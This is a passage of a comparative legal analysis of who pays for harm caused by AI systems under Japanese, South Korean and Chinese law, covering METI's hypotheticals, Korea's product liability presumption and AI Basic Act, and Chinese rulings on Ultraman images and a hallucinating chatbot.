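In the second version, the employee recognises V and uses the picture because V will attract customers. The clothing company is plainly liable. It is harder to decide whether the developer helped the clothing company, and METI compares the developer with a company that leased karaoke machines. In 2001 the Supreme Court held the leasing company liable because it had supplied a machine to a bar without checking that the bar had obtained, or at least applied for, a copyright licence. Unlicensed use was likely and criminal, and the leasing company could easily have checked.

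An image generator has many lawful uses, and infringing the right of publicity is not a crime. METI therefore expects a developer to give warnings and take reasonable technical precautions, but not to vet its customers. This developer had trained its model on compressed versions of about a billion images, which makes exact copying less likely, and had removed celebrities' names from the image descriptions. Nobody had reported another picture resembling V, so METI concludes that the developer is not liable. The answer could change if certain prompts reliably produced images of a particular celebrity, or if the developer made no changes after V complained.

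In the third version, the developer trains its model on pictures labelled with celebrities' names and sells it as a way to make pictures of celebrities. METI thinks selling the AI may then itself infringe V's right, whatever the customers do with it, because the celebrities' faces are what the developer is selling. METI acknowledges the opposing view that only the customers make and use V's image. METI's own view seems more persuasive, because a developer that advertises celebrities' faces should expect its customers to make pictures of them.

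### The inspection AI

In METI's other main example, everyone may have been careful. An inspection company X-rays bags for a bag manufacturer and uses AI to look for bits of metal. Under set conditions, the AI finds about 98% of objects of at least one millimetre, and people review the images where its result is uncertain. The combined process is more accurate than human inspection alone and takes about half the time. Nothing serious goes wrong for three years. In the fourth year, the AI misses a two-centimetre cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

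The bag manufacturer must pay the customer, however carefully it arranged the inspection, because a bag with a blade in it has a manufacturing defect. The result would be the same if the manufacturer had run the AI itself.

The inspection company is liable only if it was careless, and METI compares its AI with human inspectors. In a similar dispute that did not involve AI, the Tokyo District Court held in 2014 that an inspector did not have to find every object, only to inspect well enough that a person of average attention would find most of them. This AI does better than that and handles a volume that people would struggle with, so METI considers it very likely to be substitutive. The company then has to show that it made sensible arrangements, such as having experienced reviewers examine the difficult images and regularly checking that the model has not deteriorated. If it did, it did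 not also need to look at every image that the AI passed. If it had ignored signs that the model was getting worse, both the manufacturer and the injured customer could have a claim against it.

The AI's developer had to reduce missed objects as far as reasonable and explain where people should stay involved. METI would judge the AI's accuracy against the work of a reasonable inspector and the developer's promises to the inspection company. If the AI met both standards, the developer would probably not be liable to the customer.

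The manufacturer may therefore have to compensate the customer and be unable to recover the money from anyone else. This is defensible because the manufacturer sold the bag, can insure against such injuries, and can negotiate a stricter contract with its inspector. The customer can collect without understanding AI.

The outcome is worse for the victim when there is no defective product. In another METI example, an online school's AI agent tells a customer that a public subsidy covers a course, although the school's own records show that it does not. The customer enrols and loses money. If the AI normally did better than human staff, and both the school and the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim would fail, though contract law might let the customer cancel. As AI improves, it should harm fewer people, but under METI's approach those it does harm may find it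 harder to show that anybody was careless.

### Proof and disclosure

METI states the cause of each hypothetical accident so that it can discuss the law. A real worker injured in a warehouse does not know whether the robot had a bug, a dirty sensor or trouble recognising a stepladder, and each cause leads to a different defendant. As METI acknowledges, the victim has the burden of proof, while the companies often hold the evidence.

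A Japanese court can order a party to a case to produce documents. If the party refuses, the court may accept the other side's account of what the documents contain. It may also accept as true the fact that the documents were meant to prove, if other evidence would be extremely hard to find. Companies can resist by claiming a trade secret, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. Companies whose value lies in their AI models are likely to make this claim in almost every serious case.

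Courts have also sometimes relaxed the burden of proof. In 1996 the Supreme Court presumed negligence by a doctor who had ignored the precautions on a drug's package insert without good reason. A business that ignored the instructions for an AI system might likewise be presumed negligent. In 1957 the Court held a doctor liable for an infected injection without deciding whether the fluid or the needle caused the infection, since the doctor would have been at fault either way. In 1994 the Gifu District Court required the defendant in a dispute over a river barrage to show first that the structure was safe, because the defendant held the safety data. METI thinks such reasoning could help in AI cases, especially where life and health are at stake, but stresses that it is exceptional.

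Product liability law offers a more regular way to ease the victim's burden of proof. Some courts have presumed a defect once the victim showed that something abnormal and harmful happened during ordinary use. This works well when an appliance catches fire, but less well when a robot turns left and hits someone, because its designers may have intended it to turn left. A court can still find it abnormal if the robot suddenly starts moving dangerously for no apparent reason. METI warns that in less obvious cases the victim may have to prove that the robot departed from its intended design.

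A victim who proves carelessness may still be unable to prove that it caused the injury. METI gives the example of a company that used an inspection AI with 70% accuracy when it should have used one with 90%. Out of 100 blades, the worse AI misses 30 and the better one would have missed 10. If those 10 are among the 30, the better AI would have caught the other 20. Any one victim can therefore show only a two-in-three chance that the better AI would have prevented the injury, which may well fall short of the "high degree of probability" that Japanese courts require.

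Other evidence about the particular blade could close the gap. Courts have occasionally awarded damages in proportion to the probability instead, as in some cases on Minamata disease, which is mercury poisoning from industrial pollution. In the example, each victim would recover two-thirds of the loss, and the company would pay for roughly the harm it caused overall. METI attributes those decisions to their unusual facts and doubts that courts would apply the approach widely to AI.

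The study group was also concerned that companies may prefer to pay a settlement rather than disclose how their AI failed. A settlement compensates the victim, but other companies learn nothing from the accident. The group therefore suggested coordinating lawsuits with regulators' collection of accident information.

### The AI Promotion Act and product liability reform

Japan's general AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, does not give injured people a new claim for compensation or make existing claims easier to prove. It gives the national government a coordinating role and sets out the responsibilities of those who develop and use AI. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no penalties for those that do not. The government can look into cases where AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance or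 advice.

This follows from Japan's deliberate policy of considering new regulation only for risks that it cannot expect businesses to handle voluntarily.

The Product Liability Act, which the Consumer Affairs Agency oversees, has hardly changed in three decades. A background paper from 内閣府 (2025) records only one amendment, which adjusted the time limits for claims to match a 2017 reform of the Civil Code. The Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, has recently heard discussion of a larger reform. In December 2025 it heard from Matsumoto and from Nakamura Masato, a lawyer who presented a paper on why the Act needs amending. According to the agenda of 消費者委員会 (2025), Nakamura also submitted an amendment drafted by a group of product liability campaigners in 2015, and material on lawsuits over a Lancia Delta car and over a heated toilet seat and a wood-fired boiler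 that caught fire. People who sue manufacturers in Japan were struggling with the Act long before AI became a concern.

The Commission returned to the subject on 22 June 2026, when it heard from the Consumer Affairs Agency about product safety and from Iris Holdings about how the Act looks to a business, according to the meeting's agenda (消費者委員会, 2026). A week later it heard from a risk consultancy and from a lawyer on how people use the Act in consumer complaints and in court, according to that meeting's agenda (消費者委員会, 2026). The hearings were only an inquiry and did not change the definition of a product.

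Besides software, reformers have the liability of sellers to consider. Matsumoto's slides note that Japan has no rule making a seller liable when it cannot identify the manufacturer or its own supplier, although Europe had one even under its old directive. This could matter for cheap robots sold online. If a customer orders one directly from a foreign seller, there may be no Japanese importer, and the victim may have to look for a manufacturer abroad.

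### Is interpretation enough?

There is a good case for working with the old law. Article 709 is general enough to apply to technology nobody had imagined when parliament enacted it, and courts have already moved from judging bank clerks to judging cash machines. A new statute would need to define AI, and a definition from even five years ago would probably fit today's systems badly. Interpreting the old law also helps people who have already suffered harm, whereas new liability rules normally apply only to later events. It also avoids treating two victims differently because one was hit by a forklift and the other by a robot.

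METI's guidance makes that approach more practical because a company can see that it should explain its system's weaknesses, keep people involved where the AI is unreliable, and watch for deterioration. But Shirane and Yasuda (2026), lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, point out that only future court decisions will show how much care each party owes. Those decisions will come slowly, especially if companies settle the cases they expect to lose.

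The main criticism is that clearer duties do not give victims evidence. METI wrote the guidance to reassure businesses that were hesitating to use AI, and it helps a company plan its precautions more than it helps an injured person find out which ones the company skipped. The presumptions could help, but a victim has to decide whether to sue, and pay a lawyer, before knowing whether the judge will apply one. Companies can fairly reply that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that a presumption in every AI case would make careful developers pay whenever they could not explain a model's behaviour.

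Parliament could meet that objection with a narrower rule that presumes a defect or negligence only when a company fails to keep or produce reasonable records of what its system did. A careful company could comply fairly cheaply, and an injured person would no longer lose simply because the company held the logs. Judges can already approach this result case by case through document orders. They have much less room to extend product liability to software supplied on its own, because no ordinary reading of "movables" includes a chatbot. Covering such software would take an amendment.

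## Who pays for harm by AI under South Korean law?

South Korea, like Japan, has no special statute on AI liability, so a person harmed by an AI system has to rely on the Civil Act's fault rule or the Product Liability Act. Under a 2017 amendment, Korean courts presume a defect if the victim proves three facts, which goes further than the Japanese statute. But in cases of suspected sudden acceleration, families have struggled to prove that the driver was using the car normally. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds safety duties and small fines but gives victims no claim for damages. It could still help them by requiring some companies to keep records that may become evidence.

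### Fault and product liability

Article 750 of the Civil Act sets the general rule of fault liability, under which the victim has to prove carelessness. Claims against the company behind a chatbot or a loan-screening model usually rely on this rule, because neither involves a physical product.

The Product Liability Act, in force since July 2002, imposes strict liability on manufacturers. The lawyers Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that it applies to any manufactured or processed movable object, including one built into another object or a building. It covers injury and damage to other property, but not damage to the product itself. A bystander who never used the product can also claim. Kim and colleagues add that people must claim within three years of learning of the damage and normally within ten years of the product's supply.

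As in Japan, the word "movable" excludes software supplied on its own. The lawyer 김윤명 writes in *EU 제조물책임지침 개정안(Proposal)의 주요 내용과 시사점* that product liability has not extended to software or digital services.

The Act's original text, *제조물 책임법* (2002), defines defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, the same three kinds that lawyers distinguish in Japan. A product has a design defect if the manufacturer could have reduced or avoided the harm with a reasonable alternative design but did not adopt one. The Act also treats a product as defective if it otherwise lacks the safety that people can normally expect.

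In Korea, the question of whether a better alternative design was available is part of the statute, which makes design claims harder than the term "strict liability" suggests. Someone hit by a robot that failed to recognise a person has to identify a better design, such as one with another sensor, a lower speed or different training data. Doing so usually requires an expert and the manufacturer's own test results. Japan's statute is vaguer, but METI gives the same question the most weight when interpreting it.

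Article 4 includes a development-risk defence like Japan's, but a manufacturer loses the defence if it learned, or could have learned, of the defect after supplying the product and did not take appropriate steps to prevent harm. This limit suits connected machines well, because a company that receives fault reports from every robot it has sold will find it hard to argue that it could not have known of a defect.

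### Three facts and a presumption

The legislature added article 3-2 to the Act in April 2017 to ease the victim's burden of proof. The victim must prove that:

1. the damage occurred while the product was in normal use;
2. its cause lay within the manufacturer's practical control; and
3. such damage does not normally occur without a defect.

The court then presumes that the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that something else caused the damage.

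The Supreme Court had developed a similar rule before the amendment, including in a 2004 judgment. The court reasoned that only the manufacturer understands how it made a complex product, so an ordinary person can hardly prove scientifically what went wrong. If a hospital robot topples onto a patient, for example, the patient could show that the staff were following the manual, that the balance system was the manufacturer's, and that such robots do not normally fall over, without having to find the faulty line of code.

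The 2017 amendments also let courts award up to three times the actual loss when a defect causes death or serious injury and the manufacturer knew of the defect but did not take appropriate measures, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Korean courts do not generally award punitive damages otherwise, but the Serious Accidents Punishment Act allows up to five times the loss for certain serious accidents that harm the public.

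The higher award depends on what the manufacturer knew. If a robot's brake fails and causes a loss of 100 million won, and internal emails show that managers knew the brake was defective, the court could award up to 300 million won. A manufacturer that had never read its fault reports could argue that it did not know about the defect, but it would still owe the 100 million won.

### The Gangneung crash

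Disputes over sudden acceleration are the best Korean test of the presumption so far. The cars are not autonomous, but the families say that a car accelerated without the driver telling it to, and the manufacturer knows far more than they do about the car's electronics.

In December 2022, a woman was driving her 12-year-old grandson through Gangneung in a Tivoli Air, a small SUV. The car hit another car and then sped on for about 30 seconds with a loud noise. It passed through four intersections, struck a kerb and fell into an underpass. The boy died and his grandmother was seriously injured. The family blamed defective software in the car's electronic control unit and sued the manufacturer, KG Mobility, for 920 million won (about $650,000).

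The Gangneung branch of the Chuncheon District Court dismissed the claim in May 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause* reports the court's reasons as explained by Yeom Geonwoong, a professor of police and fire administration. The car's event data recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed for the last five seconds. The court accepted this record and concluded that the grandmother had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. In a road test, the speeds of a car of the same model differed from the recorded speeds by 8 to 14 km/h, but the court thought this gap too small to matter. The first collision could have affected the car's performance, and no test could fully reproduce the accident. The boy's father said immediately that he would appeal, though Yeom thought the result was unlikely to change.

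The recorder is strong evidence, but it covered only five seconds of a run that lasted about thirty. It also recorded what the car's electronics registered, and the family claimed those electronics were faulty. If the same fault could affect both the engine and the record, the record would not settle the matter. A court would need evidence that the recorder measured the pedal independently, and the manufacturer is best placed to provide it.

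Two months later, the Supreme Court made such claims harder in another case, *2020다263758 손해배상(기)* (2025). In May 2018, a car travelled about 300 metres along the hard shoulder of a motorway at more than 200 km/h, with its hazard lights flashing, then crashed through a barrier, killing the 66-year-old driver and her husband. The driver had been in good health, had no record of speeding fines, and had driven at 80 to 100 km/h earlier in the trip. An appeal court presumed a defect from these facts and held the car's importer liable.

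The Supreme Court (대법원) reversed that decision and sent the case back. It held that a claimant who alleges sudden acceleration must prove that the driver did not press the accelerator by mistake, because a car driven that way is not in normal use. A video of the pedals would be enough. Without one, the claimant needs other facts that rule out a mistake, and a good driving record or a strange accident is not enough. Footage from other cars showed the brake lights off during the last ten seconds or so. The appeal court had suggested that an engine fault might have stiffened the brake pedal, but the Supreme Court found no established link between the two. The fire had also destroyed the car, so nobody could reconstruct how the acceleration began.

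The brake lights make the result defensible. The general rule is more troubling, because the presumption exists to help people who cannot explain what happened inside a machine. If they must first rule out the most likely alternative explanation, they have to prove much of what the presumption was meant to spare them from proving. This fits a wider pattern reported by Kim and colleagues, in which manufacturers frequently succeed by disputing normal use but rarely by disputing the other two facts.

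The presumption may help people harmed by a machine that chooses its own movements more than it helped these families. A hospital robot has no pedals, so the manufacturer could not argue that someone pressed the wrong one. It could still argue that the hospital skipped an update, covered a sensor or gave an unsuitable instruction. If the hospital had retrained the model on its own data, the manufacturer could also argue that the cause was outside its control. The third fact will probably be harder to prove than it has been with cars. A robot that recognises people correctly 99.9% of the time will sometimes fail even if nobody could reasonably have built a better one, so a single failure is not clear evidence of a defect.

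### Bills to shift the burden of proof

The Gangneung case drew attention to proposals to reform the Product Liability Act. When Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025, lawmakers had introduced eight bills on the burden of proof in the 2024–2028 National Assembly, but none had reached a vote of the full Assembly. Some would lower the burden of proof in car accident cases that require expert knowledge of complex machinery. Others would make the manufacturer prove that a defect did not cause the damage, or strengthen courts' powers to order companies to produce documents.

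Government ministries had discussed a similar change in 2023 but dropped it. Yeom attributes this to worries about the burden on carmakers, higher car prices and the lack of foreign precedents. The lack of precedents is a weaker objection now, because the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. But the directive does not make manufacturers disprove a defect in every case, so it would not be a precedent for the boldest Korean bills.

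The choice between the bills matters most when the cause remains unknown. In the motorway case, the family could not prove that the driver had used the correct pedal, and the importer might have struggled to prove that she had used the wrong one. The family bears that uncertainty under the present rule, but the importer would bear it under a full reversal of the burden of proof, unless the brake lights were enough to persuade the judge. A stronger power to order documents would not have helped much in that case because the car had burned. It could have helped more in Gangneung, where the family could have asked for the control unit's code and the tests of the recorder.

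Document orders look like the better place to start for AI. As in Japan, a narrow presumption against companies that keep no useful records could support them. Neither reform would help with a stand-alone AI service unless the Assembly also widened the definition of a product.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act regulates companies before harm occurs. It became law in January 2025 and took effect a year later. It is a binding statute, unlike the Robot Ethics Charter that the government proposed in 2007.

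The Act applies to two groups of providers. AI developers create AI and offer it to others, while AI-using business operators build products or services on AI that somebody else developed. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver as examples of developers. A company that runs a writing service on another firm's model belongs to the second group. The duties do not apply to users, such as someone who only uses an AI tool to make a film. The Act also covers foreign companies if their AI affects users or markets in Korea, and the larger ones without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

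The heaviest duties concern high-impact AI. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in the 2025 translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines this as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add fields by decree.

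| Type of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label what it produces |
| High-impact AI | Tell users in advance; explain results and the main criteria behind them; plan for risks and user protection; provide human oversight; document safety measures; try to assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Very large models | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry |

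A very large model is one trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The decree adds criteria such as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A model can fall into more than one row, so if a hospital service runs on a very large model, both sets of safety duties may apply.

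The list of fields covers AI in medical devices and transport but does not mention factory, warehouse or household robots, which can also injure people. A company that adds AI to a factory robot would therefore have no high-impact duties unless the robot fell within another listed field or a decree added a field that covered it.

### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). According to the law firm Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A provider that neglects human oversight would therefore normally receive an order first, and would risk a fine only if it ignored the order. The Gangneung family's claim was about 30 times the maximum fine, so a manufacturer should worry much more about damages.

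The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, is generally postponing these fines, as well as investigations, for a grace period of at least a year. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights. The Act's duties have applied since January 2026, and the grace period does not prevent anyone from suing for damages.

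On the day the Act took effect, the ministry was considering a longer grace period if industry conditions justified one, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (July 2026), the cyber-risk analyst Lee still treated an extension beyond January 2027 as an open question, and argued for phased enforcement and higher fines instead.

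The legislature has already amended the Act without changing liability. The largest set of amendments took full effect on 21 July 2026. Under these amendments, public bodies should give priority to AI products when buying, people who have difficulty using AI receive support, and new research institutes are allowed, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). A further amendment in October created a legal basis for sharing training data from government projects, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

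### What the Act gives an injured person

The Act does not give victims a claim for damages. The official list of its articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes criminal penalties (article 42) and administrative fines (article 43), but nothing on compensation or the burden of proof. If the ministry fines a company, the victim does not receive the money. The legislature did not follow the model of Korea's existing Personal Information Protection Act, which lets people claim damages for violations and makes the company prove that it was not at fault.

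A breach of the AI Basic Act could still support a claim under the older statutes. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients, and the provider has arranged no human oversight. The system places a stroke patient near the end of the queue, and the delay causes permanent damage. The patient could sue the provider under the Civil Act and argue that a careful company would have followed a binding safety rule. This argument is stronger than one based on Korea's voluntary AI ethics principles, but the patient would also have to show that a person overseeing the system would probably have noticed the error in time.

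The provider's records could help a claimant even more than the breach. If the provider's risk plan listed unusual stroke symptoms as a known weakness, the provider could hardly deny that it had foreseen the danger. In a claim over a physical product, such as a scanner with AI inside, the claimant could use the same document to show that the manufacturer knew of a defect, which a court must find before it can award up to three times the loss. Records of rejected safety measures could also help prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

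The AI Basic Act requires companies to document their safety measures but has no article on giving those documents to an injured person. Under the duty to explain results, the patient may learn roughly why the system ranked them low, which is useful for deciding whom to sue, but the explanation would not include the system's logs. The patient would probably need a court order to get these records, so the bills on document production could make the Act much more useful to victims without amending it.

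A ministry investigation could also produce evidence, but because of the grace period, the ministry is more likely to investigate a death than an injury or a financial loss. If the same fault killed one patient and injured another, the dead patient's family could therefore have much more evidence than the injured patient.

Companies can also defend themselves by citing their compliance with the Act as evidence of reasonable care. The ministry's guidelines explain what it expects, although Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes them as interpretive and not legally binding. Compliance should count for less in a product liability claim, because the main issue there is the product's safety rather than the company's care.

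### Too vague or too weak?

Start-ups complain that the Act is vague and burdensome. In a December 2025 survey by the industry group Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The group's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, told reporters that founders felt "a bit of resentment" at having to go first. The group also feared that companies would choose safer but less innovative products to avoid legal risk.

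The start-ups answered the survey before the Act took effect, so it is better evidence of uncertainty than of cost. By September 2026, companies were still confused about what counts as high-impact AI, and the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, asked for 19 changes. One of its complaints was that AI for a company's internal use faces the same rules as AI for customers, Busan Ilbo (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. Looser rules for internal AI would reduce paperwork, but they could also leave employees with fewer records to rely on if the company's system harmed them.

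Civil society groups object that the AI Basic Act does too little for the people AI affects, citing its low fines, its grace period and duties that concern procedures more than safe results. Lee gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of the US company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such an image, with a fine of up to 30 million won if the label was missing, but the label would do little for the person in the photograph. Other Korean law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them, and a victim can sue under the Civil Act. But a criminal case against a user does not compensate the victim, and a civil claim against the provider requires proof of fault.

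On liability, the civil society criticism is stronger than that of the start-ups. Clearer definitions would address much of what the start-ups dislike, and the ministry can provide many of them through decrees and guidelines, but it cannot create a claim for damages that way.

### What the government plans

The government's AI action plan of February 2026 emphasises the companies' concerns more. Its 99 tasks and 326 recommendations mostly promote the AI industry. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee and Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) criticises the AI Basic Act's regulatory provisions as not clear, fair or practical enough. The Committee first considered delaying the Act, but settled for proposing later amendments because a delay was difficult to negotiate with the National Assembly. The plan's item on AI legislation recommends creating a group to prepare those amendments and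 improving coordination between ministries, but proposes nothing on compensation for people injured by AI.

The plan does propose to reverse the burden of proof in one kind of dispute, when a company claims damages for stolen technology, including AI technology. For these claims, it would also introduce a Korean form of evidence disclosure and require the competition authority to submit materials. The argument for these measures is that a small company can rarely see what a larger one did with its technology. A patient injured by a robot can rarely see what the manufacturer did either, and usually has less money for lawyers than a small company.

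The plan also warns that robots and self-driving vehicles can threaten bodily safety, and asks the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare preventive measures against malfunctions by the end of 2026. Elsewhere it calls for moving from advance control of companies to support after the event, based on the companies' autonomy and responsibility. This would make liability more important, since products would face fewer checks before reaching the public.

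*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) describes nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would treat AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. None of the proposals it describes would give victims compensation. The bill on agents could still help them if it passed, because a company that had set no limits would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

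On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing statutes before creating new ones, except to fill gaps in areas such as defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The government is therefore unlikely to propose a separate AI liability statute soon. Reform is more likely to come through an amendment to the Product Liability Act, which could apply the same rule of proof to a robot and to a car like the one in Gangneung.

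## When is a Chinese AI provider liable for what its model produces?

In China, a provider usually has to compensate a victim for what its model generates only if the provider was careless. Chinese courts have already decided several disputes over model output. Binding rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, make providers answer to regulators for illegal content, but compensation depends on the Civil Code. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court instructed lower courts to apply the Code's fault rule to AI unless a statute provides otherwise.

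### What a provider owes the state

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes but bind companies. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

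Article 9 gives a provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content. Chinese internet rules distinguish producers, who make content, from platforms, which carry content made by others. An AI company therefore cannot tell the regulator that it merely hosted its chatbot's answers, even though no employee wrote them.

According to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a provider whose model generates illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise improve the model, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law with its service, and run a complaints system with published procedures and deadlines. Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, set minimum requirements for marking content as AI-generated and recording which model or platform made it.

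A draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final Measures require only that providers take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. A wrong answer therefore does not by itself breach the Measures.

The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries enforce the Measures, each in its own field. They can impose the penalties in statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes provide none, they can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person can complain to the regulator and may get the output stopped, but will not receive compensation that way.

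To get compensation, that person has to sue under the Civil Code. The Measures can still help with the lawsuit, much as South Korea's AI Basic Act can, because a provider that had no complaints channel or left off a required label will find it harder to show reasonable care.

### What the Civil Code offers a victim

The Civil Code contains several rules that a victim could use against an AI company.

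| Rule | When the defendant is liable | Use against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fault (article 1165) | It was careless and caused harm | The usual rule for chatbots and image generators |
| Product liability (article 1202) | Its product had a defect that caused harm | Physical products, such as robots |
| Notice (article 1195) | An online service did not act promptly after a proper notice about a user's content | Output that infringes someone's rights |
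| Knowledge (article 1197) | An online service knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did not act | Obvious infringement, even without a notice |

Under article 1166, a court can impose strict liability only where a statute provides for it, so a judge can't extend it to chatbots just because they seem dangerous. Presumed fault also needs a statutory basis, and the Personal Information Protection Law supplies one for companies that harm people by processing their personal information. Zhu's proposal to presume fault when an AI gives false information about someone would fit within that provision.

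Lawmakers wrote the notice rule for websites that carry other people's posts. If a user posts a stolen photograph, the photographer can send the website initial evidence of the infringement and proof of identity. The website must then pass the notice on to the user and take suitable steps, such as deleting the picture. If it delays, it becomes jointly liable with the user for the additional harm. Lawyers call this a safe harbour because a website that acts promptly is generally not liable for what its users post. The knowledge rule in article 1197 is an exception for obvious, or "red flag", infringements.

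Both rules assume that a user did something wrong and the company failed to stop it. That is often true when a user asks an image generator for a famous character, but not when someone asks a chatbot an innocent question about a neighbour and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction.

### Two rulings on Ultraman

In 2024, a Shanghai company with rights in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, won cases against two AI companies in different internet courts. The courts reached similar results by different reasoning.

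The defendant in Guangzhou ran a website that offered a chatbot and an image generator. Users who entered prompts about Ultraman got pictures substantially similar to the character. The Guangzhou Internet Court found that the pictures copied or adapted protected features and concluded that the company had infringed copyright. The court did not ask whether the company knew about the pictures, could have prevented them, or played a smaller part in making them than the user did. Ran and colleagues read this as a possible form of strict liability.

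That label may make the ruling seem more radical than it was. A court can order a company to stop an infringement without finding that it was careless, and the Guangzhou court considered the company's fault when deciding damages. A careful provider might therefore still have had to block the pictures, but it might have paid little or nothing for those it had already generated.

In the other case, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an existing image model to a particular character or style. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform did not directly infringe copyright, because the users chose what to generate and the platform neither uploaded the pictures nor published the results. It also held that a provider has no general duty to screen everything in advance.

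The platform still lost, because it had carelessly helped its users infringe. According to Ran and colleagues, the court considered factors including how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made money, and whether it had taken reasonable preventive measures. But the court refused to order the platform to delete everything related to Ultraman, since users might lawfully study the images or enjoy them privately.

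The facts explain part of the difference. In Guangzhou the company's own service produced Ultraman from a simple prompt, while in Hangzhou the users supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons. But the Guangzhou court did not rely on that distinction, and Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's decisions. A provider in 2024 could not be sure whether good precautions would protect it from a finding of infringement or only reduce the damages.

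### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court returned to fault liability in the case of Liang, whose chatbot had described a non-existent university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites a court notice of 29 December that already described the judgment as legally effective. December must be right, and because parties normally have 15 days to appeal, the court probably ruled by the middle of that month.

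#### Why the promise did not bind the company

Besides the AI's lack of legal personality, the court gave two reasons why the company did not owe the 100,000 yuan. First, the chatbot had not expressed the company's intention, because it was not the company's agent or messenger and nothing showed that the company had set it up to offer compensation. Second, Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise, because a chatbot's answers are so unpredictable.

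The point about the company's intention matters most to other companies. Businesses often make binding contracts through machines, for example when an online shop's software confirms an order. A company that programs its customer-service chatbot to offer refunds is using the chatbot to express its own intention, so the Hangzhou reasoning might not protect it. Customers could also rely on that chatbot more reasonably than Liang could rely on his answer, because they expect a shop's service desk to know the shop's refund policy, whereas Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university that its provider did not run.

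#### Why the answer was a service

The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the provider was careless. It based this classification on the lack of a workable quality standard and on the Interim Measures, which describe generative AI as a "service". It added that strict liability would overburden providers and hinder innovation, contrary to government policy.

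The argument from the Measures is rather weak, since regulators chose the word "service" to define whom they supervise, not to decide who pays victims. The argument about quality standards is in some tension with the court's reasoning on negligence, which required providers to use the industry's usual technical measures so that their systems reach the average reliability on the market. If a court can identify average reliability for that purpose, it could perhaps also use it to decide whether a chatbot is defective. A defender of the judgment could reply that checking a company's precautions is easier than saying how many wrong answers are too many.

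#### What care the company owed

The court described the duty of care as adjustable, because the technology changes quickly and people use it for many purposes. It considered what the company had to do in three areas:

- **Illegal content.** Providers must review toxic, harmful or illegal output strictly. They have no comparable duty to guarantee that ordinary information is correct, and the court thought that checking every answer was beyond current technology.
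- **Warnings.** Providers must tell users prominently that an AI generated the content and that it may be wrong. Questions that affect someone's safety or property need a more explicit warning at the right moment.
- **Reliability.** Providers must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry. The requirements are higher for services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

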